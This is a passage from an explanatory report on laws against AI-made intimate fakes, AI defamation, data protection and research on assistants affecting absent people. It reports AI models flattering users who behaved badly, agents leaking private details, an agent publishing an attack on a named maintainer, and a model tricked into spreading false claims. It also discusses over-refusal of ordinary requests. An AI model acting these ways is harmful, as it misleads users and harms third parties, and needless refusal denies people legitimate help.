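The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created separate offences for publishing authentic pictures and "digital forgeries". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person depicted did not consent and that the publisher intended or caused harm. They must also prove that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and that it is not a matter of public concern. For an authentic picture, they must prove that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

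Congress also specified that agreeing to the creation of a picture, or sending it to one person, does not amount to agreeing to its publication. This matches Citron's point that consent to one use does not extend to every other use. But the Act does not make it an offence to create a fake and keep it private.

The content test comes from an earlier statute, under which a picture must show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, or else sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. This leaves out some pictures that many people would consider sexual. The 19th (2025), a news organization, points out that a viral fake video of Donald Trump licking Elon Musk's feet would not necessarily qualify.

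A forgery must also be "indistinguishable" from an authentic picture when a reasonable person views it as a whole. A publisher might argue that a prominent AI label takes a picture outside this definition. *S. 1837*, a bill that the Senate passed, has its own definition of a forgery, which applies regardless of labels. According to *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, by C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims, it is also unclear whether the Act protects a woman whose body is shown with another woman's face, since viewers may be unable to identify her.

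The Take It Down Act's offences took effect immediately, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog. Platforms' duty to remove intimate images began a year later, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) soon sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed victims to a site for complaints about platforms that had missed the removal deadline.

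#### England and Wales

The basic English sharing offence requires no bad motive. A person commits it by intentionally sharing an intimate picture of someone who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they do. 5KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, explains that an earlier offence required intent to cause distress, and that people blamed this requirement for low prosecution rates. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison. The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* also contains offences for sharing intimate pictures to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification.

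Since February 6, 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has also made it an offence to create an intimate fake of an adult, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. Parliament had approved the offence the previous year, and *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), by the British law firm Wiggin, attributes the timing to the Grok controversy. When a court decides whether the maker reasonably believed that the person consented, it must consider any steps the maker took to find out. A user who never asked the colleague would probably struggle with that defence.

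Requesting such a picture is also an offence, even if nobody makes it, but the request must be directed to a person or available to people. Asking Grok in a public reply on X would probably qualify, because other users could read the request and respond. It is less clear whether a private request that a chatbot refuses would qualify, because a chatbot is not a person and the user has not created anything.

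The content test in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* is broader than the American one. It treats intimate parts as exposed if they are visible through wet or transparent clothing, or if only underwear covers them. But it excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", other than breastfeeding, so an image of a woman in a bikini is normally not covered. The exclusion depends on what people generally wear in public, so a woman who has never worn a bikini outside her home has no more protection than one who posts beach photographs every week.

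The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or supply generators of intimate fakes, punishable by up to three years in prison. The offence has applied since June 29. A supplier has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such pictures without consent. Relying entirely on the user's word might not be enough, although courts will have to decide what else a company should do. JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* (2026) describes a government amendment to the bill that would make platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours.

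#### European Union

The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies to AI systems more than to individual pictures. It prohibits companies from offering a system that generates realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without the person's explicit consent to that output. A company breaks the rule if its system is intended for this purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks adequate safeguards.

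Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, so agreeing to appear in a swimwear catalogue would not cover a nude picture. AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), a policy brief written before the final vote, called for a similarly precise definition and for the ban to exempt images of people who do not exist. The final rule meets both demands. A tool designed to make intimate pictures must also include a way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

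The content test is narrower. The regulation expressly excludes partial nudity that does not reveal intimate parts, and it gives try-on apps as an example of a lawful use. It also permits edits that neither increase exposure nor change the nature of a sexual act. If a woman sent someone a nude photograph, he could therefore change the background to her office without breaching the ban. Yet the new setting might harm her more than the original picture, and sharing the result could still be a crime.

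The AI Act's rules for users generally do not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The ban would therefore be more likely to affect the company behind an image generator than an individual who edits a staff portrait at home. National criminal law governs that individual's conduct.

The ban is set to take effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, so there is no record of enforcement yet. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) notes that violations fall into the AI Act's highest penalty tier, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as with Grok.

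The European Commission's original proposal did not include the ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the ban is meant to address real harms, but objects that legislators rushed it through when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

A U.S. appeals court has blocked a Minnesota law against "nudified" photos, showing how vulnerable a ban on tools can be in American courts (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The law bars websites and developers from letting users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. It took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000.

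xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law was an overbroad restriction on speech. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) reported the state's reply that the law was "narrowly tailored" to non-consensual sexual imagery. The Trump administration's Justice Department supported xAI, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*.

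On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. His main reasons were that xAI had delayed suing and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). Frank also wrote that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. On October 2, an appeals court suspended the law while xAI's appeal continues. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it does not settle whether the law violates the First Amendment.

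Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, condemns nudification apps but considers the law badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. The way the law treats consent may affect whether it is constitutional. MPR News describes it as covering realistic images that show an identifiable person with a newly visible body part, and mentions no exception for people who agree. Without one, the law would resemble X's January rule and would also stop a woman from making a nude image from a photograph of herself. An exception for consent would make the law easier to defend as a privacy rule, as in *Austin*, but companies would then have to find out who had consented.

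### Removal within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act's removal duty raises a different free-speech objection, because it requires no court ruling before a platform removes a picture. The person depicted, or someone she has authorized, submits a signed request. It must identify the picture, state in good faith that she did not consent, and include contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

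Critics fear that platforms will remove lawful material to be safe, because they risk action by the FTC if they ignore a valid request but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful picture in good faith. US copyright law lets the person who posted the material contest a removal notice and seek damages if the notice was knowingly false, but the Act's removal section does neither. It also lacks the exceptions for matters of public concern and voluntary public exposure that apply to the criminal offences. A politician might therefore demand the removal of a newsworthy picture that a journalist could lawfully publish. Trump added to this fear in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself.

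Supporters can reply that the duty covers only a small class of pictures. An insulting cartoon or an unflattering photograph is not an intimate image, even if a politician calls it one, and a moderator can usually tell by looking whether a picture meets the Act's content test. Fast removal also matters, because a mistaken removal is easier to undo than the spread of an abusive picture. The Act also lets an authorized person make the request, so the friend in the Instagram case could have acted for the woman in the video with her permission, provided the video met that test.

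The test of X by Li and colleagues supports both sides. X acted only on the reports that relied on copyright law, so a legal duty can make a platform act quickly, but those reports were filed in the names of women who did not exist. The reply to the critics is strongest for nude pictures of private people and weakest for news and consensual pornography, where the picture may meet the content test and a false claim is hard to detect. A right to appeal and a penalty for deliberate lies would address much of the objection without giving platforms more than 48 hours to act.

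### Forum activity after the bill passed

A law could also discourage people from making fakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for such an effect on three sites that host sexual deepfakes: 4chan and two others they call Websites A and B. They studied the 48 weeks from November 2024 through September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepfakes, a leading site for such material, shut down a week later after losing a service provider. Because the events were close together, the researchers treated them as a single intervention.

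For each section devoted to fakes, they constructed a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of other pornographic sections on the same site that had followed a similar trend before the intervention. The difference between actual activity and this control afterwards is the estimated effect:

| Section | Measure | Average weekly difference |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, AI and fakes | Posts | +737 |
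| Website A, AI and fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17, not significant |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | –65, not significant |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sustained fall in activity, which rose on most measures. They hand-labeled 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board, and 86.1% asked for sexual fakes. Most targets appeared to be private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

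This is good evidence that the bill's passage did not scare users away from these sites, but weaker evidence that the bill or the shutdown caused the increase. Activity on Website A began to rise in March, before the House vote and around the time of a British compliance deadline. An outage shut 4chan down for 11 days in April, and a result as extreme as 4chan's would occur by chance one time in ten. Image generators were also improving, which could have increased AI-generated posts without affecting other kinds of pornography.

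The study also could not measure total activity. Users of MrDeepfakes had to go somewhere else, and these sites were obvious destinations, so activity could rise there even if it fell overall. The data end almost eight months before the removal duty began. The researchers found no evidence of removals on any of the three sites during the study, so they could not test what happens when platforms comply.

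Some users paid attention to the law. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan user who wrote in August 2025 that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in the UK. Making it was still legal because the creation offence was not yet in force, but sharing it was already illegal. The study concludes that measures aimed at a single point are probably insufficient, and it also recommends stricter rules for payment processors, model hosts and file-sharing services.

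### Defamation by AI

Unlike these laws, defamation law might help a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of theft. It protects reputation against false statements made to other people, regardless of wording.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court considered a false accusation by ChatGPT. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked the chatbot to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. It replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the group, although the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Riehl soon established that this was false and never published it.

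The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its limitations and Riehl had other reasons for doubt. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

These reasons would not protect a company in every case. If an employer had believed the same sentence and refused to hire Walters, the harm would have been much greater. A warning may help the reader, but it does not protect the person accused if the reader ignores it.

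Later plaintiffs have tried to show more damage. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, saying it lost customers after Google's AI summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year because its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Starbuck and Meta settled in August, which left no ruling for other courts to follow, and Starbuck then sued Google separately.

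A statement can be true of one person and defamatory of another. In *Battle v. Microsoft* (2023), the aerospace educator Jeffery Battle alleged that Bing had mixed up his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had gone to prison for a terrorism-related offence. The court sent the dispute to arbitration without deciding whether Microsoft had defamed him.

### Data protection

European data protection law may help before anyone suffers measurable damage. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. This definition is not limited to particular content categories, so it can include a false accusation, a home address, or the images of the fully clothed woman in the café and the colleague in her swimsuit.

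The GDPR does not always require consent. A company can rely on other grounds, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's interests, and journalism has special protection. People may also process data for purely personal or household purposes. That exception could cover a user who edits a portrait and shows nobody, but it does not automatically extend to the company that provides the tool. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing information about people on an openly accessible website goes beyond household use. Spain's data protection authority issued the fine over the fake nudes in Almendralejo, and the same law could in principle have applied to tamer pictures.

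The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb relied on this rule in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had told Holmen that he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, and had included real details about his family and hometown. A defamation claim would have been difficult because Holmen had received the false statement himself, but the accuracy rule applies whether or not anyone else saw or believed it.

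Regulators have started to apply these principles to image generators. On February 23, 2026, 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement on AI systems that depict identifiable people without their knowledge or consent. *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026), from Britain's ICO, highlights their concern about harm to children. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authorities adopted joint statement on AI generated imagery* (2026) notes that the statement covers defamatory content as well as sexual pictures. The European Data Protection Board's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy* says that the Board's chair signed on its behalf. The joint statement shows that many regulators see unauthorized depiction as a privacy problem in its own right, though it creates no new offence and imposes no fine.

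### Likeness rights

In the United States, many states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control certain uses of their identity, including some that don't involve a photograph. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the singer Bette Midler had declined to take part in a car advertisement, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backup singers to imitate her. The song was innocuous and the agency had permission to use it, but a federal appeals court ruled that deliberately copying a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could violate her rights under California law.

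Tennessee extended this protection to AI with the ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024. The law protects people's voices as well as their photographs and likenesses. It also applies to companies that offer a tool whose main purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without authorization. That provision probably wouldn't apply to a general image generator, even if some people used it for that purpose.

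These rights protect the professional model in the swimwear example better than they protect the colleague. If the model had agreed only to a catalogue and the shop put her edited picture on billboards, she could argue that the shop went beyond the commercial use of her likeness that she had permitted. She would not have to show that the picture was sexual, false or embarrassing. The colleague has a harder case, because many publicity laws cover only advertising or trade, and the person who edited her portrait was not selling anything.

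## Text assistants: requests and advice about someone who is absent

A user can also harm the colleague without using her picture. Suppose the user asks a text assistant to write an email to their manager accusing the colleague of taking credit for other people's work. The email may be polite and contain no private information, but if the accusation is false, she could still lose a promotion because of it.

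Her consent matters less here than it did for the swimwear edit. She would probably object to the email even if it were true, and people must be able to make true complaints about someone without that person's permission. The truth of the statements, who reads them and what the reader does next matter more. An assistant often cannot tell these things from the text, just as it cannot tell from a picture whether someone consented.

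### Users and non-users

Many assistants work for one user at a time and base their answers on that user's instructions, preferences and stored data. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when such an assistant involves other people. It distinguishes users, who address or operate the assistant, from non-users, who do neither. An assistant can still affect non-users by handling information about them, picking up their voices or images, or exposing them to what it writes or does.

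The review identifies five ways other people become involved. Three are direct: several people share one assistant, an assistant writes to or negotiates with someone for its user, or separate users depend on the same memory or other infrastructure. The other two are indirect: the user's messages and files may contain information about a non-user, or a microphone or camera may capture that person.

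The colleague in the email belongs to the fourth group, the non-users whom researchers have studied least. Chen and colleagues counted 123 cases of involvement, of which 100 were direct, 15 came from microphones, cameras or an assistant's physical presence, and only 8 came from information about someone else. These figures reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often each situation occurs.

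The studies described 118 risks, which the review sorts into five domains:

| Domain | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaching the wrong person | 52 | An agent with access to email reveals a private message |
| Loss of control over decisions and resources | 21 | An outsider persuades an agent to act against its user's interests |
| Confusion about who is speaking | 20 | An assistant mixes up the histories of two family members |
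| Poor coordination of groups | 17 | A travel plan ignores one person's wishes |
| Social disruption | 8 | People sharing an account monitor one another's prompts |

Researchers had implemented or tested a response to 32 of the 118 risks (27%), had only proposed one for another 70, and had done neither for 16. The tested measures that give affected people some control mostly limit what microphones and cameras capture, for example by filtering out a bystander's speech. Ways for bystanders to consent in real time or opt out are still proposals, as are limits on agents that piece together sensitive facts about a user's friends from scattered emails, messages and calendar entries.

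None of the five domains covers advice that harms the person being discussed. This may partly reflect the review's scope, because a single-user assistant is supposed to give its user private advice.

### Advice about a conflict

Advice can harm an absent person if it persuades the user that a quarrel is entirely her fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested for this kind of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, in 11 language models. They looked at replies that clearly approved or disapproved of something the user had done or planned, and calculated the share that approved:

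| Material | Items | Models' approval rate | Human approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing harmful conduct | 6,560 | 47% | Not given |

The 87% figure depends on the reported 48% difference being in percentage points, as the rest of the study suggests. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts on which the community's verdict went against the author. Individual readers may well have disagreed with that verdict.

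The harmful conduct included deception, irresponsibility and harm to relationships. In one example, the user makes someone wait out of spite. In another, the user considers putting a former supervisor's signature on some work. The 47% covers only the statements on which a typical model took a clear position, which were 1,432 of the 6,560, so the model explicitly approved of roughly one in ten overall. But Cheng and colleagues also found that people often understood a neutral reply as approval.

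They then ran three experiments to find out what such replies do to the people who read them. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved of their conduct or agreed with Reddit. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to approve or disapprove. The table compares people who received approval with people who received criticism:

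| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

"Repair" here means apologizing, taking the initiative to improve the situation or changing one's own behavior. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label significantly weakened the effect on people's judgments.

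The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider her point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Participants still rated these replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Training models to please users may therefore make the models worse for the people those users talk about.

No group in the experiments received a neutral reply, so it is unclear how much approval made people stubborn and how much criticism made them conciliatory. The experiments also measured only intentions, and nobody asked the other person in the conflict what happened afterwards. Some participants in the live chats may have been right about their conflict, in which case being less willing to apologize would not have wronged anyone. The models are also no longer current, since the study first appeared in October 2025.

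Most of these replies would not fit the usual content categories. "You did what was right for you" matches none of Llama Guard's 14 categories. The forged signature might fall under one of its crime categories, but making someone wait out of spite would not. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a "distinct and currently unregulated category of harm".

The error bound does not account for the models' mistakes here, because the Reddit users also had only the post author's side of the story and still concluded that the author was in the wrong. The evidence was in the text, so a better model could have found it.

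### One side of the story

A better reader cannot solve the problem when the user leaves out the important part or makes it up. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, study how assistants respond to claims that they cannot check. One of their nine families of scenarios, "Third-party stakes", covers requests whose consequences fall on a specific other person whom the assistant knows only through the user. Its ten types of request include:

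- a complaint to a landlord about a neighbor
- a report on an incident at work, based on the user's version of the shift
- a reference letter asserting achievements that only the user can vouch for
- an apology for someone else to send, based on the user's account of what that person did.

Lasnier and colleagues had an AI model write 2,000 conversations across all nine families, each with a trusting and a distrustful reply. Both replies had to be helpful, so the distrustful one could not be a refusal. In one conversation, a user wants a reference for a boy applying for a forestry grant. The user knows him from a community garden and says he is a natural leader who handled all the seed funding honestly. The trusting reply offers a letter about his leadership and integrity, while the distrustful one offers a letter about his gardening skills and experience managing the funding.

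If the praise is false, it is most likely to harm the funder and a better applicant who loses the grant, and the user may not know either of them. If it is true, the distrustful reply harms the boy, who is also absent, by weakening his letter. An assistant therefore cannot protect absent people just by doubting everything a user says about them.

The researchers used the pairs to train an adjustment to six models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. According to an AI judge, the adjustment made replies to 200 new conversations more trusting or less trusting, depending on its direction. People agreed with the judge on 78% of 60 sampled comparisons.

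Lower trust also made the models safer in other tests. At the strongest distrustful setting, Llama 3.1 70B's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 25.5% to 11.2%. A milder setting only slightly reduced most models' performance on harmless tasks, but the strongest could make them overly cautious.

These results show that developers can adjust how far a model relies on its user. The published results do not separate requests that could affect third parties from the rest, so they can't be used to judge how much trust in the user would be fair to the neighbor. The safety tests are also about different problems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page or bank record.

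A content category would not help much with the complaint to the landlord. A sentence like "She plays loud music after midnight" is neither hateful nor threatening, and as with other accusations, a reader cannot tell from the wording whether it is defamatory.

### Passing on other people's information

A true statement can also do harm if it reaches the wrong person. If the colleague misses a meeting because of a hospital appointment, an assistant might properly tell the person covering for her but not the whole office. Several recent tests apply Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to such decisions.

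Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *IDP-Bench*, wrote 97 scenarios in which one person's decision to share something reveals information about others. They involve material such as group photographs, contact lists and shared chats. The researchers questioned eight open models from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families:

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Does the information belong to several people? | Over 90% for six of the eight models |
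| Who else does it concern? | 54–80%, depending on the model |
| Would sharing it be appropriate? | 60–96%, depending on the model |

Most of the models could therefore detect that other people had a stake in the information, but often could not identify them. The scores on the last question are harder to interpret, because the correct answer was always "no". A model that objected to every request, including harmless ones such as sending friends a holiday photograph, would have scored 100%.

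A model may also reveal private information while carrying out a task, even when it can identify that the information should stay private. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 AI agents that handle a user's messages, calendar and other apps. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list.

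On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of 117 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did so least often, in 13.7%, and included all the required information in 81.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 96.6% but disclosed something inappropriate in 98.3%. The researchers had searched for scenarios that made other models leak, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The comparison between agents is more informative and shows that an agent can be discreet and still do most of its work. Three simple safeguards also reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points in runs where agents attempted the task, and made the agents more useful.

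Refusing to use stored information is a less attractive solution. *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, counts leaks and helpful answers over the same 729 tasks. These are four of its seven configurations:

| What the assistant can recall | Tasks with a leak | Helpful answers | Helpful answers without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Everything, placed in the prompt | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
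| What a memory system called MilaMem retrieves | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| The same, limited to what the task needs | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

By the strictest measure, the assistant with no memory did slightly better than the one with everything in its prompt. Limiting recall to what the task needed worked best, but more than half of the tasks still ended with a leak, an unhelpful answer or both.

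Training can help as well. *It Takes Two* (2026) tests a training method on CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark in which an assistant learns more and more about its user over a series of tasks. After 48 tasks, a small Qwen model had disclosed about 26% of the user's attributes in the wrong setting at least once. The new method kept this below 5%, while an earlier one reduced it only to about 21%. This is encouraging, but it concerns information about the user, who can notice a leak and complain, which an absent friend usually can't do.

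*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) included absent people more deliberately, and balanced its scenarios between those where the information concerned the user, a third party or several people. In the study, 599 people judged pairs of replies by AI agents. Two people judging whether the same reply leaked sensitive information agreed 78.4% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, but some probably reflects real differences over what people may pass on. The judges were all outsiders, and the person the information was about might have been stricter than any of them.

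Privacy categories fit these cases only loosely. Llama Guard's privacy category could cover the colleague's hospital appointment, because it is sensitive and not public. But as with the woman's home address, the harm depends on who receives the message. Tamber and colleagues write that the task takes "more than predicting whether a message contains sensitive content".

### When an agent publishes

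A chatbot's reply usually goes to one person, who can check it or discard it. An agent that can post online removes that safeguard. In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer. He had not asked the agent for anything, and anyone could read the article and form an opinion of him.

Whether a content category would flag such an article depends on how the agent writes it. A harassment classifier could recognize insults or threats, but it would have more trouble with a calm article that accuses a named person of treating others unfairly, because honest critics write such articles too. A defamation category would apply only if the accusations were false, which raises the same problem as the complaint to the landlord.

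In another case, from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of AI agents cited by Chen and colleagues, someone used a false identity to make an assistant broadcast false claims about another person. Checking the sender's identity might have stopped this without any judgment about the claims.

The person under attack may also struggle to learn who is responsible. According to Chen and colleagues, an agent's action can combine its user's request, messages from other people, stored memories and retrieved material. Mark Walters, by contrast, knew that ChatGPT had produced the false statement about him, and the one journalist who read it did not believe it.

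### Refusing to discuss other people

Most talk about absent people is ordinary, and an assistant that avoided it would be nearly useless for personal questions. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. Such advice requires discussing the partner. Helping a user support a depressed brother, write a eulogy or ask a manager for more money also requires discussing someone who is absent.

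Refusal could be most harmful to people who are being abused. A woman might ask whether it is normal for her husband to read her messages and decide whom she sees. She can give only her own side, and he would certainly not consent to the conversation. If the assistant declined to discuss him, she might conclude that she had said something wrong, and she may have nobody else she can safely ask. The child in Egal and Taskin's example, whose message a classifier might suppress, is in a similar position.

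A model that doubts her too much could harm her even if it doesn't refuse to help. The Reddit posts in the sycophancy study all came from people whom others had judged to be in the wrong, so a model could improve its score by criticizing users more often. If it then urged this woman to see her husband's point of view and apologize, it would make her situation worse. The study does not show how often less sycophantic models would make that mistake.

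An abuser can also describe himself as the victim. A controlling husband might tell the assistant that his wife is secretive and unstable and ask how to find out who she is meeting. A careful assistant could infer that he wants to monitor her, but it could not verify his description of her from his account alone.

When most users are honest, helping everyone also leads to fewer mistakes than refusing everyone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 complaints to landlords are false and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the rest. An assistant that helps with all 1,000 makes 50 mistakes, while one that refuses them all turns away 950 people with a real problem. Refusing would be the better rule only if helping with a false complaint were more than 19 times as bad as refusing a true one.

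This is a strong argument against refusing, but it does not justify every kind of help. In the live chats about real conflicts, both the critical and the approving chatbot discussed the user's problem. In *TRUSTMI*, both replies carry out the request. An assistant could likewise write the complaint to state what the tenant heard and when, without adding that the neighbor is inconsiderate or deserves to lose her home. An honest tenant would lose little, and the landlord would have something specific to ask the neighbor about.

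## How a model can weigh the interests of someone who has not consented

An assistant that limits a complaint to what the tenant heard protects the neighbor without needing her permission. It will do so reliably only if its developer has told or trained it to consider her interests. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave, but the companies differ in how much they leave to the model's judgment.

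### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines that context is enough to override. Images, web pages and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model treats any instructions in them as information.

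An absent third party has no place in this ranking, at least in the October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). Mikomi, the costume performer, wrote a public post refusing to let Grok alter her photographs. A model following the Model Spec would treat such a post as evidence of what she wanted, but it would not have to obey her. Her refusal could still determine the model's response if one of OpenAI's rules made that response depend on consent.

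OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. Both mainly concern teenagers or general style and accuracy. The notes mention no change to the rules on privacy or sexual content, although each revision included small edits.

OpenAI's privacy rule is a root rule. The model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. What counts as private depends partly on context. In OpenAI's examples, the model provides the phone number of the mayor's office but not the mayor's personal cell number, and it refuses to collect the home addresses of a company's employees.

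This rule would protect a woman in hiding if her violent former husband asked the model to find her address. It would protect her less if he already had a file containing the address. OpenAI lets users have the model translate, summarize or reformat restricted material that they supply, because this adds little risk. In one example, the model turns an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should assume that the user has permission to supply the material. That assumption is reasonable for someone organizing a reunion, but not for someone who plans to sell the list to telemarketers. OpenAI leaves such abuse to monitoring and other checks outside the model, since the model often lacks the context to judge.

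The rule on sexual material depends mostly on content. Outside contexts such as news, art or science, the model should not produce erotica or "depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities". "Non-consensual" here describes the activity depicted, so a fake of the colleague in a consensual sex scene would not meet that description, although the ban on erotica would still block it. OpenAI says it is exploring ways to allow erotica in age-appropriate contexts while drawing "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. This seems to be a comment on the company's plans, not an instruction to the model. Under a ban on erotica, the model does not have to distinguish a love story about invented adults from the same story about a colleague, but it will have to wherever OpenAI allows erotica.

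Under a weaker rule on abuse, the model should not harass or insult individuals by default, but an explicit instruction can switch this off if no other rule forbids the result. In OpenAI's example, a balding professor asks the model to "roast" him, and it does. The professor is giving up his own protection, but the rule's wording does not clearly distinguish his request from a user's request for the same jokes about a balding colleague who has not consented. OpenAI's usage policy would still prohibit that user from harassing the colleague with the jokes.

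OpenAI also tells the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking whether the woman in a photograph has consented is arguably a question about her and not about the user's intent, but the model would still be asking in order to decide whether to refuse.

Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI trusts the user less. In one example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to talk him out of voting for a candidate. The model should offer general arguments but not tailor them to him, because a user could otherwise pose as the person he wanted to manipulate. The same reasoning applies to a user who poses as the woman in a photograph.

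### Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. It published a new constitution for its Claude models on January 21, 2026. According to Lawfare, the constitution sets out high-level values without dictating exactly what the model should do in each situation, and those values take precedence over other instructions from Anthropic or users. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as arguing that models in unfamiliar situations must "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

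The Grok episode shows why weighing the absent person's interests might help. X's rule on revealing clothing could not stop users from having Grok put women in hijabs to mock them. A model that considered whether the woman would object, and whether the user wanted to degrade her, could refuse such an edit without a rule about headscarves. But users would find it harder to predict how this model would handle the labelled picture of the colleague at a protest.

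OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accepts that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters, and compares the Model Spec to a constitution that also needs case law. But it argues that intelligence alone does not tell a model which trade-offs to make. A more intelligent model might estimate more accurately how likely the colleague is to object, but someone would still have to decide how many honest shoppers it should turn away to protect her.

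### Training a model on written rules

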